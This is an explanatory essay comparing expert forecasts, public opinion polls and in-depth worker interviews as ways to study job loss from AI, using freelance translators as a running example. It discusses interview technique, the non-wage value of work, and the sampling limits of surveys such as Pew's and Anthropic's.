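# Interviewing workers about losing their jobs to AI, compared with expert and public opinion surveys

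## Three ways to ask about AI and job loss

Researchers have three main ways to find out what people expect or fear from artificial intelligence (AI) at work: asking experts for forecasts, polling the public, and interviewing workers whose jobs AI is changing. Forecasts and polls produce numbers about jobs, growth and worry. Long interviews produce accounts of particular working lives, in which people often talk about skill, judgment and standing as well as pay. Whether surveys overlook losses of skill, judgment and standing depends on what "overlook" means and on how far the interviews can be trusted.

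AI displacement is easy to confuse with exposure. Displacement is the loss of a job, or of the main tasks in it, because AI does the work instead. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), use the related term "displacement effect" for capital taking over tasks that labour used to do. Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI can do or that people already use it for. Translators are among the most exposed workers. A Publishers Weekly article on the working conditions of literary translators cites a 2025 Microsoft study that put translators and interpreters at the top of its ranking, with 98% of their work overlapping with things people had asked Microsoft's Copilot assistant to do. That overlap shows only what people try to use Copilot for, not whether any translator has lost a client.

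### One translator, three records

AI can displace a freelance translator while she still has an occupation and an income. For example, her agency might stop sending her texts to translate and instead pay her a lower rate to correct an AI model's translations, which the trade calls post-editing. This counts as displacement because she has lost the main task in her job.

Expert surveys collect forecasts from specialists rather than accounts from workers who have lost their jobs. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 professionals from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 forecasters with unusually accurate records, and a comparison group from the general public. Respondents forecast growth, productivity, labour force participation and the concentration of wealth in the United States in 2030 and 2050, first based on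 their overall expectations and then assuming slow, moderate or rapid progress in AI. They also judged six policies. The survey was thorough, taking respondents eight hours on average.

These forecasts could include the translator in the participation rate, which counts everyone who has a job or is looking for one. She had a job before the agency changed its practice and still has one, so her case leaves the rate unchanged. If the agency dropped her, the rate would change only if she stopped looking for work. The same economists also ranked 43 groups of occupations by expected job growth between 2025 and 2030, as HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force* describes. That ranking is closer to her situation, but its 43 groups cover the whole economy, and a headcount forecast doesn't describe the work that the remaining translators do.

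A pollster might ask the translator directly, probably with a closed question, which offers a fixed set of answers. In an Ipsos poll of December 2024, which *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) cites, 65% of people worldwide expected AI to cause job losses and 43% expected it to create jobs, so some expected both. Her answer would record a belief about the economy, which she might hold whether or not AI had affected her own work. A survey of her trade comes closer to her own experience. The Society of Authors, a British writers' organisation, surveyed its members and other authors in January 2024 and received 787 responses. Among the translators, 36% had already lost work to generative AI, as the European Writers' Council reported in *SoA Survey UK* (2024). That figure reflects the systems available in early 2024, but even in a survey about newer systems, the translator would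 have to decide for herself whether a switch to post-editing counts as losing work.

An hour-long interview with a translator would probably start with her last assignment. Such interviews are usually semi-structured, meaning that the interviewer works from a prepared list of topics but can follow up on what the person says. Most of the questions are open, so people answer in their own words. In *Does GenAI reliance undermine translators’ roles and identities?*, Mao and Zheng (2026) asked translators to describe their role in a single phrase, once for the time before generative AI and once for the time after. They also asked whether clients' or employers' expectations had changed.

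Interviews produce transcripts of what workers say. For *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI*, Chechelnitsky, Gururaja and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 translators for about 45 minutes each in January and February 2026. One in-house translator summed up the employer's attitude as "couldn't you go so much faster?" Because that translator had a salaried job, a forecast of labor force participation would not have captured this pressure, and the translator might have answered "no" to a survey question about lost work.

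Interview studies also lose information, but later than polls do. A poll respondent fits her experience into a category when she answers, while in an interview study the analyst categorizes what she said afterwards. Chechelnitsky and colleagues, for example, labelled passages of their transcripts by theme (known as coding), merged the labels into a list of 63, and then sorted those into broader themes.

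Surveys can ask open questions too. Karger and colleagues had their forecasters write out their reasoning, then counted the considerations that came up. *Is it AI or PE that worry translation professionals* (PE is post-editing) is based on open questions in a larger survey. But a written survey doesn't allow for follow-up, so if a translator writes "it's not really translating any more", nobody can ask her what she means.

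She might mean at least two things. One is about her professional identity, the part of her sense of self that comes from her occupation. According to the organisational research that Mao and Zheng draw on, this identity depends both on performing the role and on other people recognising what separates a professional from a layperson. Post-editing can weaken both, because she no longer composes the text and the client may think anyone could do her job.

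The other concerns dignity at work, which means that others treat a person as someone of worth in their job and that the person can see themselves that way. A person can lose their identity or their dignity without losing both. If an agency ends its translation business honestly and with generous notice, a translator there might lose her identity as a translator but keep her dignity. A clerk who never cared for the job can be humiliated in it without losing any identity.

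### What the wage leaves out

An economist could accept all this and still ask what is left to compensate if AI makes the economy richer and the state or the employer replaces the translator's lost earnings.

The answer turns on the non-wage value of work: what a job gives a person besides pay, such as purpose, status and company. Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, give it a precise form. Let w be a worker's wage per unit of work, ℓ the amount she works, T her income from other sources, and α the strength of what the work itself gives her, which they call its amenities. They look for the payment z that would leave her exactly as well off without the job as with it:

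U(T + z, 0, 0) = U(T + wℓ, ℓ, αℓ)

The three entries in each bracket are what she can consume, how much she works and the amenities she enjoys. If she gives up the job, she gains free time and loses the amenities. If the three parts simply add up, as Korinek and Juelfs assume for much of their analysis, whether z is above or below her old earnings depends on which of the two she values more. If she values the free time more, z is smaller than her old earnings, and replacing her full wage leaves her better off. If she values the amenities more, z is larger. A translator who earned £30,000 might need £38,000 to feel no worse off, so a benefit of £30,000 would leave her worse off in a way that no income statistic shows. There may also be no z at all, because no amount of consumption would make up for losing the work.

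How many workers fall into each group is an empirical question that the model cannot settle. Korinek and Juelfs suspect that the amenities are small for most people. They cite 2022 Gallup figures in which nearly 85% of employees worldwide were either not engaged at work or actively disengaged, and infer that most of these employees would stop working in exchange for a payment smaller than their wage. This is a serious objection to generalising from devoted literary translators, but it is not conclusive, because a person can find the tasks dull and still miss the colleagues, the routine and having an answer when asked what they do.

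Their policy conclusion depends on the same unknown, α. As machines take over more production, they argue, a planner who wanted the greatest total welfare would phase out human work, beginning with people who produce little and do not enjoy their jobs. People whose amenities from work exceed a certain threshold should keep working even if their output has no market value. The planner would need to know each worker's α, which forecasts of growth and participation do not include. Asking workers would not fully settle the matter either, because Korinek and Juelfs allow for people who misjudge what work does for them. One person might overrate it and neglect a family, while another might underrate it and become lonely after giving it up. An interview with the translator therefore records what she believes her job means to her, and that belief may be mistaken.

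In this model, the amenities come with the work, so someone on a basic income could keep translating for its own sake. The economist Joshua Gans gives a reason to doubt this in *Replaceable but Employed* (2026), a US National Bureau of Economic Research working paper that first appeared in July. He models workers who value both producing something useful and knowing that their own contribution makes a difference. A machine that could do the task doesn't make their work less useful, but it reduces the difference they make, even if nobody ever uses it. On that account, the translator's unpaid translations would be as good as ever, but she would know that a reader could have had something similar in seconds.

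Gans then follows the loss through the labour market. If wages adjust, the employer has to pay more to fill a job that has become less meaningful, so a machine that could not have competed with the original job may now displace the worker. If existing contracts hold wages fixed, current workers bear the loss, up to the point where staying is no longer worth it to them. The machine's developer can profit from the lost meaning only where wages respond to it, because its invention then raises the wages against which it sets its fee. An invention can therefore be profitable and still leave society worse off. In his July abstract, Gans called this a "meaning externality", a cost that falls on people outside the decision, and added that a developer might profit by demonstrating a machine publicly before licensing it to anyone.

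This harm is hard to measure because it can occur while employment is steady, and where wages adjust, it shows up as a raise, which most readers of the statistics would take for good news. But all of this follows from an assumption about what workers value. Researchers have to find out from translators whether they care that a machine could have done the job, or care only about the pay and the finished page.

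The distinction also matters when choosing remedies. Most economists in the survey by Karger and colleagues supported retraining workers for an economy with AI. A good course might restore the translator's income in another occupation, but it would not give her back her work as a translator. The Yale economist Robert Shiller has argued that public policy should weigh job quality, including people's sense of identity and meaning, alongside inequality. Governments need evidence about both to do this.

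### What "surveys miss it" can mean

The claim that surveys miss these losses covers three separate claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The simplest explanation is that the questionnaire has no item for the concern, which can be checked by reading it. Karger and colleagues asked mainly about growth, productivity, participation and wealth, so a forecaster who worried about professional identity would have had to raise it unprompted in the written reasoning. Surveys can ask about identity and dignity, however. Mao and Zheng followed their interviews with a seven-minute questionnaire, Durham University's *How GenAI usage influences translators’ professional identity (survey)*, which asks translators whether they agree that generative AI "has diminished my sense of professional achievement". Other statements concern respect from clients and the value society places on translation.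 Showing that the influential surveys seldom ask about such things would require counting how many do.

A survey can also ask the right question but fail to record what people mean by their answers. Three translators might all tick "agree" when asked whether clients respect them less. One has had her rate halved, another has a client who sends machine output and calls it "nearly finished", and the third has noticed only that nobody asks her advice any more. The survey records the same answer for all three. To show that this happens, researchers need to ask the same person to tick an answer and then explain it, or randomly assign people to an open or closed version of one question. Mao and Zheng come close, with 41 interviews and 268 usable questionnaires from one profession in spring 2025, but they collected the two in separate rounds and do not match each person's questionnaire answers to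 that person's interview. Losing this detail may also be harmless, for example if the same government policy would help all three translators.

The remaining possibility is that the person would not disclose the concern in that setting. The translator may be unwilling to admit to humiliation on a form her agency sent round, but willing to admit it to a patient stranger. It is just as possible that she is too proud to say it to someone's face but would write it on an anonymous form. A longer questionnaire with better questions would not help, because what holds her back is who is asking and who might find out. Testing this requires asking similar people the same question in different settings, ideally assigned at random.

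An interview transcript alone establishes none of the three. If the translator spends twenty minutes talking about the loss of her craft, she has the concern and will voice it to this interviewer. We can't know whether she would also have ticked a box for it until someone gives her a survey that includes one.

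## How a semi-structured interview draws out a concern

Most people begin an interview by talking about their hours, their clients or their software rather than their professional identity. The interviewer has to get from there to what worries them without suggesting the worry. The order of the questions does much to prevent this. Plain questions about events come early, when the interviewer has revealed the least, and questions that carry the researcher's own ideas come late.

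Nayak, Gautam and Varanasi (2026), in *Concerns and Strategic Responses of Older Workers Navigating Generative AI*, held semi-structured interviews with 21 people in India who had taken, or were about to take, a job between their main career and full retirement. Participants were 47 to 71 years old, worked in jobs such as writer, lawyer, journalist and financial manager, and earned about $1,100 a month on average. The interviews took place by video, in English, between January and March 2025, and lasted 60 to 90 minutes. Each participant received a gift card worth about $15, roughly double what the average participant would earn in that time, assuming a 160-hour month. Nineteen of the 21 used ChatGPT, and one was just trying out its new agent feature, so the accounts mostly concern the chatbots and the image and voice generators of early 2025.

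### The guide

The interview guide, a prepared list of topics, helps different interviewers cover the same topics and reminds them of any that a talkative participant might crowd out. Consistency mattered in Nayak and colleagues' study because more than one author conducted interviews. Their guide had four parts: the participant's work in the post-retirement job, how generative AI had entered that work, what benefits and difficulties the AI had brought, and what the participant had done about the difficulties.

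An interview guide can fail by omitting a topic or by suggesting an answer. The interviewers in this study asked only about AI's effects on the job, so participants might have attributed a fall in rates to AI even if it had another cause. The interviewers also asked participants to describe difficulties, so their answers are weak evidence of how common those difficulties are.

The researchers also revised the guide during the interviews, based on their reading of the early transcripts. This lets a researcher pursue something unexpected. However, the first participants aren't asked the questions added later, so a count across all 21 would combine answers from people who were asked different questions.

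### From an ordinary day to one incident

The first part of the interview guide included the question "Can you walk me through a typical day of your work?" The question is easy to answer and doesn't hint at what the researcher hopes to hear, though participants already knew the subject from a screening survey about their use of AI tools. The answer also gives the interviewer a list of tasks, which is needed to judge whether AI has taken over a main task or a marginal one.

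Asking workers to describe a typical day can draw an inaccurate answer. In *Using Interviews to Understand Why*, the sociologists Small and Cook (2021) cite a study of religious attendance in which people answered more accurately about the last service they went to than about how often they went, because they took the general question to be about the kind of person they were. A writer may likewise describe a typical day of drafting when she spent all of yesterday correcting machine text. Asking about yesterday avoids this, though yesterday may have been unusual.

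The interviewer then asks the participant to describe a particular event. Nayak and colleagues asked for "a specific moment when you first encountered GenAI in your work context" and for a concrete situation where it had caused difficulty or tension. An event has a date, other people and an outcome, so the participant can recall what happened instead of theorising.

Describing a specific incident also helps a reader separate what a worker saw from what he concluded. A content strategist in the study said that his monthly load had gradually dropped from 1,000 pieces to 650 after his employer brought in an AI tool. He believed that managers were feeding some of his work to the tool. He could count the drop, but his explanation for it is a plausible guess. Incidents can also mislead when the most vivid one is taken as typical. Small and Cook report that people tend to assume that whatever they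 recall easily influenced them at the time.

The interviewees were concerned about much more than pay. Those still planning a post-retirement job could not tell which of their skills would be useful in it. Those already in one found that clients wanted speed and volume and placed less value on the judgment interviewees had developed over their careers. A freelance writer who used to earn four or five cents a word now had competitors asking for one cent, and a client told him that AI produced the text for free and that the quality didn't matter.

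Participants also described ways of coping, which the authors call "AI resilience". Those who had changed fields kept experimenting with which tasks to hand over to AI, while those who had stayed reserved certain tasks, usually decisions, for themselves. A voice-over artist compared her narration with three synthetic voices and began touching up the synthetic ones by hand. Some of this resilience probably comes from how the authors selected participants, because they chose people with at least two years' exposure to the tools, which excluded anyone who had given up work rather than use them.

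### Three probes and a leading one

A probe is a follow-up question that prompts a person to explain, illustrate or extend an answer. The following invented exchange involves the translator whose agency now sends her machine translations to correct.

The interviewer asks a translator how work has been, and she says, "I worry about work drying up." If the conversation moved on there, an analyst would label this a fear about income. Instead the interviewer asks when she last had that worry. She says it was on Tuesday, when the agency sent her a machine-translated patient leaflet and asked for a quick tidy. The interviewer asks what happened with the leaflet. She says it told patients to take a tablet with food, when the original said on an empty stomach. She corrected it, and the agency paid her for forty minutes. "Nobody mentioned it." The interviewer repeats her last words and asks her to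 say more. "They used to ring me about things like that," she says. "It took me fifteen years to learn to spot them, and now nobody can tell that I did."

The worker is now talking about a skill and about having no one to recognise it. The interviewer asked her to describe a particular occasion and what followed, and to say more about a phrase she had used. None of these questions contained the words "skill", "respect" or "recognition". She is still worried about income, so an analyst who recorded only her last answer would misreport her concerns.

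Suppose the interviewer had replied to her first remark with "Is it partly that they don't value your expertise any more?" She might well have said, "Yes, nobody values it now." An analyst could give both transcripts the same label, but here the interviewer supplied the idea and she agreed to it, much as she might tick a box on a form, and she may have said yes partly out of politeness. Her answer also leaves out the leaflet and the phone calls that stopped coming. She may really feel unvalued, but this answer is poor evidence of it. Sympathy can do the same damage. Saying "That must have been humiliating" after the leaflet story would have given her a word she had not used.

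Researchers have measured how much interviewers influence answers, but the simplest way to check a single quotation is to read what the interviewer said just before it. Nayak and colleagues quote their participants without the preceding questions. For example, an architect who was moving into teaching watched a colleague produce a complete drawing from a simple prompt and worried about the loss of hand sketching, which she called part of "the work identity". A reader can't tell whether "identity" was her own word or one she repeated from the interviewer. The researchers told participants that they were neutral about the tools, which should have helped, but they also stated their key assumptions during the interviews, which may not have helped.

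### The future and the close

Interviewers usually ask about the future late, once the participant has described the present in some detail. Nayak and colleagues' guide had no section on the future, and they name older workers' ideas of their future at work as a subject for further research. The topic still came up when a financial consultant said he expected AI to take over budgeting, reporting and forecasting within five years. A prediction like this may rest on what he has seen at work or on what he has read in the news, and a bare question such as "Where will your job be in five years?" would not show which.

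A more useful question changes one thing about a concrete case and holds the rest fixed. Small and Cook recommend such counterfactual questions, and cite Cook's research in rural China. Parents there said they valued sons and daughters equally, but gave different answers when Cook asked how their plans for more children would have changed if a particular son had been a daughter.

An interviewer could ask the translator whether anything would still bother her if the agency paid her old rate for post-editing. If she says no, her worry was mostly about income. If she says yes and brings up the phone calls, she is describing part of the non-wage value of work. The question is hypothetical, though, and people do not always act as they say they would.

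At the end, the interviewer asks what the conversation has left out, so that the participant can raise a concern the researchers did not anticipate. Small and Cook also repeat older advice to keep talking after the recorder is off, when the interviewer can find out whether the participant held something back and perhaps arrange a second meeting. The close can fail simply because time has run out. It can also fail because the participant makes the important remark after the recording stops, and the interviewer then has to reconstruct it from memory and ask permission to use it.

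### Why "why" is a hard question

Nayak and colleagues wanted to know why people were worried and why they had changed how they worked, but none of the questions quoted from their interview guide begins with "why". Small and Cook explain what can go wrong when an interviewer asks about motives directly. Their argument covers only motives for past actions, and only those the person thought about before acting, so it applies more closely to "Why did you leave the agency?" than to "What worries you?"

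Suppose the translator is asked why she left and answers, "Because of AI." She could be hiding that the agency dropped her over missed deadlines, which would be deception. She could have the order of events wrong, which is recall error. She could be giving AI as the reason because it sounds sensible and few people would question it, which Small and Cook call "reasonableness bias". She may never have decided to leave, and the jobs may have thinned out until she stopped opening the emails. Presenting that as a decision is "intentionality bias". Or AI may have been one of several reasons, along with a sick parent and a client who paid late, and she stopped at the first one that seemed enough ("single-motive bias").

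Interviewers usually counter intentionality bias by asking how something happened. The sociologist Howard Becker, whom Small and Cook quote, found that asking "why" made people defensive and brief, whereas asking "how" drew out stories that included other people's actions. Knowing when events happened helps counter reasonableness bias. In one study, people who had run from a house after an explosion said they wanted to get out before it blew up, but when they ran they could not have known that more blasts would follow. An interviewer who knows when the agency adopted machine translation can check the translator's account in the same way.

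To counter single-motive bias, the interviewer can ask whether there was any other reason. A Salvadoran immigrant in San Francisco told the sociologist Cecilia Menjívar that snow was the reason she hadn't followed her husband to Washington. When Menjívar pressed her at their next meeting, she added that she had found baby-sitting work and could support herself.

These techniques can backfire if the interviewer misjudges the problem. If a translator honestly gives one of her three reasons and the interviewer treats her as if she were lying, she may come up with a motive she never had. Small and Cook warn that misapplied techniques can produce longer but less accurate answers. In the invented exchange about the leaflet, the third answer is fuller than the first, but that alone does not make it more reliable.

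In *What good are interviews for thinking about culture?*, Pugh (2013) argues that researchers should expect people to contradict themselves and should use the contradictions in their analysis. If the translator says that it's only a job and then spends ten minutes talking about the phone calls that stopped, her indifference may be pride. The interviewer can ask her about it, and the analyst can keep both statements.

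### Bewley's interviews with employers

Economists have generally preferred to infer motives from behaviour. Truman Bewley, a Yale theorist, instead interviewed people to learn why companies in a recession lay workers off rather than cut everyone's pay. His book *Why Wages Don't Fall During a Recession* (1999) is the main precedent in economics for taking such interviews seriously. In *A Depressed Labor Market as Explained by Participants* (1995), Bewley reported holding 334 interviews with 372 people between April 1992 and April 1994, mostly in Connecticut. Of the interviews, 258 were with people in companies, usually owners or personnel managers. The others were with counsellors of the unemployed, union leaders, recruiters, management consultants and labour lawyers.

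Bewley relied much less on a guide than Nayak and colleagues did. He faxed people a list of questions beforehand and then let them talk, for an hour and a half on average. He left questions about economic theories until the end because, as he explained in *Work motivation* (2009), they sometimes stopped the conversation and led people to try to think like economists. He took notes instead of recording because he feared a recorder would frighten people.

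Bewley heard his central idea in his first interview. In *The Work Goes On* (2026), a podcast from Princeton University's Industrial Relations Section, he recalled naively asking why the company didn't cut pay instead of laying so many people off. The man answered, "To get the misery out the door." Bewley was recalling this 34 years later and doubts that he ever wrote it down. If he remembers it correctly, a direct "why" question drew out an answer that a manager would not invent to look good.

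Other employers explained that people who lose their jobs take their unhappiness with them, while people whose pay is cut stay and resent it. They feared this resentment would weaken the loyalty and cooperation they depended on, which they called morale. They thought workers would accept a pay cut more easily if it would clearly save many jobs.

Howitt (2002), in his review *Looking Inside the Labor Market*, notes that Bewley had paid little attention to morale at first. The economist Bryan Caplan recounts on Econlib (2013) that Bewley had also sympathised with Keynes's theory that workers resist pay cuts because they compare themselves with workers at other firms, but abandoned it when his interviews contradicted it. An interviewer who ends up with a theory he did not start with is less likely to have suggested it to the people he interviewed.

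Caplan, in another post on Econlib, ranked Bewley's book among the five best works of empirical economics he had read. Howitt was nearly as warm but had doubts about the method, because Bewley had asked different people different things, his tables relied on largely subjective categories, and nobody can verify what people think. The agreement among employers and with other researchers' surveys persuaded him. Sixty-nine percent of employers said a pay cut would damage morale, and most of the rest expected people to quit. In one of the other surveys, 184 pay executives expected a 10% cut to reduce effort by about 20% on average.

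The evidence on actual pay cuts is less consistent. Bewley wrote in 1995 that the effects had not been very bad in most cases, perhaps because companies cut pay only where they expected it to work. Howitt, drawing on the finished book, reports serious morale problems at 51% of the 55 employers that had cut pay and no harm to morale at 19%.

The interviews did not settle the theory either. Howitt reports Daron Acemoglu's suggestion that bad morale might be ordinary self-interest. If each worker does best by matching what the others do, a pay cut could move everyone from cooperating to holding back. Howitt found nothing in Bewley's study to refute this, though he thought it would be hard to explain why a pay cut in particular should cause the shift.

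Bewley did not interview workers, which is the larger gap for anyone studying their losses. He wanted to but did not dare ask, because he feared that questions about hypothetical pay cuts would stir up suspicion and unrest in the companies. His evidence on how workers feel therefore comes mostly from their managers. *How do pay cuts and layoffs affect morale and productivity?* (Chaudhuri, 2023) cites a poll of more than 1,000 people in which 47% preferred a 10% pay cut that kept all staff, and 22% preferred cutting a tenth of the workforce. Bewley heard of employees who had asked for a pay cut instead of layoffs, and of managers who refused because they expected resentment to follow anyway. In a laboratory experiment that Howitt describes, participants who accepted lower wages also put in less effort, which gives the managers some support. But the employees who asked for a pay cut might have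 known better than their managers how they would react to one.

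## What expert and public surveys ask about AI and jobs

The economists and AI researchers who answer expert surveys describe what happens to other people, as did the managers Bewley interviewed. Public polls reach some workers whose jobs AI is changing, but very few from any one occupation, and most of the questions are about jobs in the country as a whole.

### Forecasts of growth and work

Karger and colleagues ran their survey from October 2025 to February 2026, so the respondents had not seen the AI models released since then. The researchers invited 4,866 experts and offered them $100 an hour. Of the 147 who finished, the researchers kept 121 and removed the rest for not fitting their definitions. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than the full group invited, so the researchers gave extra weight to answers from experienced and North American economists.

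A forecast about AI and jobs depends on guesses about both the technology and the economy. To separate the two, Karger and colleagues described three levels of AI capability at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, but its novels still need heavy rewriting by a human. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all software jobs of up to five days and replace nearly all of a customer service team. In the rapid scenario, no freelance programmer, call centre worker, paralegal or bookkeeper can outperform it, and it can write a prize-worthy novel and negotiate the contract. All three scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as a professional, whether or not anyone uses it. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%.

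Their growth forecasts were much less dramatic than these scenarios. The median economist expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year in both the late 2020s and the late 2040s, compared with about 2.4% recently. If AI progressed rapidly, the median forecasts rose to 3.3% and 3.5%. In their written reasoning, economists pointed out that electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and that ageing, trade wars and shortages of energy or chips could offset the gains. They disagreed more about what capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive.

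The forecasts for work show a larger change. The US labour force participation rate was 62.6% at the start of 2025. The median economist expected it to fall to 61% by 2030 and 58.3% by 2050. With rapid AI progress, the forecasts were about 59% and 55%. An ageing population would account for some of that decline. To estimate AI's share, the researchers compared the rapid scenario, in which participation falls by 7 points between early 2026 and 2050 from a starting rate of 62%, with the slow one, in which it falls by 2.8 points. Applied to 270 million people aged 16 and over, the 4.2-point difference comes to about 11 million, which they rounded to 10 million lost jobs.

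That number is uncertain, partly because it depends on how the forecasts were weighted. Without the extra weight for experienced and North American economists, the 2050 forecast under rapid progress would be 58% instead of 55%, a difference of about 8 million out of 270 million people. The economists were also very unsure, and the middle 80% of their pooled distribution for that forecast ran from about 45% to 65%.

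### Fifteen outcomes

Besides growth and participation, the respondents forecast thirteen outcomes: two measures of productivity, overall and youth unemployment, the employment shares of three broad sectors, wealth concentration, labour's share of income, household income, life satisfaction, the share of working hours in which people use generative AI, and AI's electricity use.

The question about life satisfaction is the only one that comes close to measuring the experience of losing work. People rate their lives from 0 to 10, and the US average in 2024 was 6.72. The median economist forecast an average of 6.7 for 2050, or 6.5 with rapid AI progress. If ten million people lost their jobs to AI and each person's rating fell by two points, the average across 270 million people would fall by only 0.07. The forecast of 6.5 therefore doesn't show whether the economists had displaced workers in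 mind.

The survey also included a multiple-choice question about AI and employment by 2050. The three options all concern the number of jobs: job losses and gains roughly balance, unemployment is severe but temporary, or AI does most jobs more efficiently than people and the disruption persists.

The most occupation-specific part of the survey was a ranking of occupational groups. Translators fall under "legal, social and cultural professionals", along with lawyers, librarians and actors. Each respondent ranked only ten of the 43 groups, so about 16 economists would have ranked the group that includes translators. Karger and colleagues also found no relationship between the economists' answers and an established measure of each occupation's exposure to language models. Exposure is only one factor in whether an occupation grows, so the result does not show that either measure is wrong.

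### Retraining, basic income and guaranteed jobs

The same survey asked whether the United States should adopt six policies. Four of them would directly support people who are out of work or whose jobs are at risk.

| Policy | What it would provide | Economists in favour | Public in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Up to $25,000 a year for two years, for displaced workers in industries at high risk of automation | 71.8% | 78.5% |
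| Unemployment insurance | 75% of former pay for up to 18 months, for workers displaced by automation | 62.3% | 64.0% |
| Basic income | $1,000 a month for every adult | 37.4% | 47.9% |
| Job guarantee | A federally funded job at $15 an hour or more, with benefits, for any adult who wants one | 13.7% | 57.1% |

Economists and the public nearly agree on retraining and unemployment insurance, but they are 43 points apart on the job guarantee. The economists rejected it even though they expected it to raise labor force participation more than any of the other policies, by one point in 2030, or two if AI progresses rapidly.

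The public's preference for guaranteed jobs over a basic income may reflect the non-wage value of work, some of which a guaranteed job offers and a basic income does not. But respondents also read that a 15% sales tax would pay for the basic income and a 0.5% tax for the job guarantee, so some may have preferred the guarantee because it was cheaper. Others may have disliked paying people who don't work. The survey did not vary the cost separately, so it can't show how much the work itself mattered.

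The public sample consists of 401 people from an online research platform who completed a long questionnaire for $30 or $40, and the researchers did not adjust their answers to match the population. The exact percentages are therefore not estimates for the whole country, but the gap on the job guarantee is too large to dismiss because of these limits.

### AI experts and the public

The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, asked AI experts and a national sample of US adults many of the same questions. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports answers from 5,410 adults and 1,013 experts. The results came out in April 2025, but the surveys ran from August to October 2024, when only a third of American adults had ever used a chatbot. The figures are now mainly useful as a historical record and for comparing the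 two groups.

Among the public, 64% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years and 5% expected more. Among the experts, 39% expected fewer jobs, 19% expected more, and a third thought AI would make little difference. The two groups differed more on concern, with 56% of the public and 25% of the experts extremely or very concerned about AI leading to job loss.

Of the experts, 39% expected fewer jobs but only 25% were highly concerned about job losses, so at least 14% expected losses without being highly concerned. They may have thought the change would be slow, society would cope, or their own jobs were safe.

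Pew's researchers found these experts by listing authors and speakers from 21 AI conferences, and 12% of those listed completed the survey. Two thirds worked at universities and 40% were students. The experts knew far more than the public about what AI could do, but most had no special reason to know about labour markets, including what happens to a cashier or translator whose work disappears.

Pew's questionnaire listed seven concerns about AI: biased decisions, impersonation, misuse of personal information, inaccurate information, people not understanding what AI can do, less connection between people, and job loss. None mentioned meaning, identity or dignity. The closest was less connection between people, but that item did not mention work. Slightly more of the public were highly concerned about it (57%) than about job loss. Another question asked whether AI's effect on "how people do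 their jobs" would be positive or negative. A translator who hated post-editing and someone who liked their work but expected to be laid off could both answer "negative".

Pew also held 30 in-depth interviews with experts who had taken the survey. Each lasted about half an hour and covered AI's effects on society, who designs it, bias and regulation. One participant whose job was largely software engineering was excited about automating code, even though "that's in competition with my job". Another asked what truck drivers would do once AI had replaced them. An interviewer could ask a truck driver the same question, but the study did not interview members of the public, so the 56% of the public who were highly concerned about job loss had no chance to explain what they feared losing.

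### How 52,000 people stand in for a country

Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the AI model Claude, published the largest of these surveys in June, in a series called the Anthropic Public Record. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. An AI company has an interest in what the public thinks of AI, but the results were unflattering. Only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about how the technology is developed and used.

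The respondents came from YouGov's panel, a pool of people who have signed up to answer surveys online. Pew instead mails invitations to randomly chosen addresses, so nearly every adult has some chance of being selected for its panel. But most people invited never join, and some who join drop out later. Multiplying the response rates at each stage gives an overall rate of about 3% for Pew's survey.

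Anthropic's survey also used quotas, which are targets for how many people of each kind to include. YouGov aimed for about 1,000 people in most states and set quotas within each state for age, gender, education and race. This gives small states enough respondents to report on separately, but it also leaves the raw sample with far too many people from Alaska and far too few from California.

Weighting corrects this by making some answers count for more than others. Suppose graduates are half of a sample but only 35% of the population. Each graduate's answer then counts as 0.7 of a person, and everyone else's as 1.3. If 70% of the graduates and 60% of the others are worried about job loss, the raw figure is 65% and the weighted figure is 63.5%. Worry did vary with education in Anthropic's results, where people with postgraduate degrees were nearly ten points more worried about job loss than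 people with a high school education or less.

Weighting can only correct for characteristics that the pollster measures and has reliable population figures for. Anthropic weighted by state, age, gender, education and race. Pew also used party, religion, volunteering and how often people go online. Neither weighted by occupation, so if translators were less likely than other people to join a panel, the weighting would not correct for it.

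The margin of error describes how far a result might be from the truth because of the luck of the draw. For a simple random sample of n people and an answer near 50%, the usual 95% margin is

0.98 / √n

A simple random sample of 51,993 people would have a margin of error of 0.4 percentage points. Anthropic reports 0.6, as expected when some answers count more than others, which makes its survey as precise as a simple random sample of about 27,000. By the same calculation, Pew's survey of 5,410 adults, with a reported margin of 1.6 points, is as precise as a simple random sample of about 3,750. The margin doesn't account for errors from a badly worded question, or from a panel whose members differ from other people in ways that weighting misses.

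### How many translators a poll reaches

Even a sample of 52,000 is too small to study translators. If, for illustration, 100,000 people in the United States work as translators or interpreters, they make up one in 2,700 of the 270 million people aged 16 and over.

- In a sample of 5,410, the expected number of translators is 5,410 / 2,700, or 2.
- In a sample of 51,993, it is 51,993 / 2,700, or 19.

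On this assumption, one of the largest surveys of American opinion on AI would include only as many translators as Chechelnitsky and colleagues interviewed, and would collect much less information about each one.

A sample of 19 translators would also have a margin of error of at least 22 points. If 64% of them were worried about job loss, the true figure for translators could be anywhere from about 42% to 86%. Doubling the assumed number of translators would raise the expected count to 39 and still leave a margin of about 16 points. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 400 translators, which would require a national sample of more than a million people. Pew's questions about particular occupations had even smaller samples, because each half of the respondents saw only five of the ten occupations listed, and translators were not among the ten.

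The practical alternative is to survey the occupation directly, as the Society of Authors did. That produces enough answers, but there is no complete list of translators to sample at random, so the people who reply may be those with the most to complain about.

### Twenty possible harms

Anthropic gave respondents a list of 20 possible harms from AI and asked them to mark each one that personally concerned them, then rate how worried they were on a five-point scale. Job loss was the most common fear overall, at 64%, and in every state. Cognitive dependency, meaning that people become unable to think for themselves, was second at 56%, and misinformation was third at 52%.

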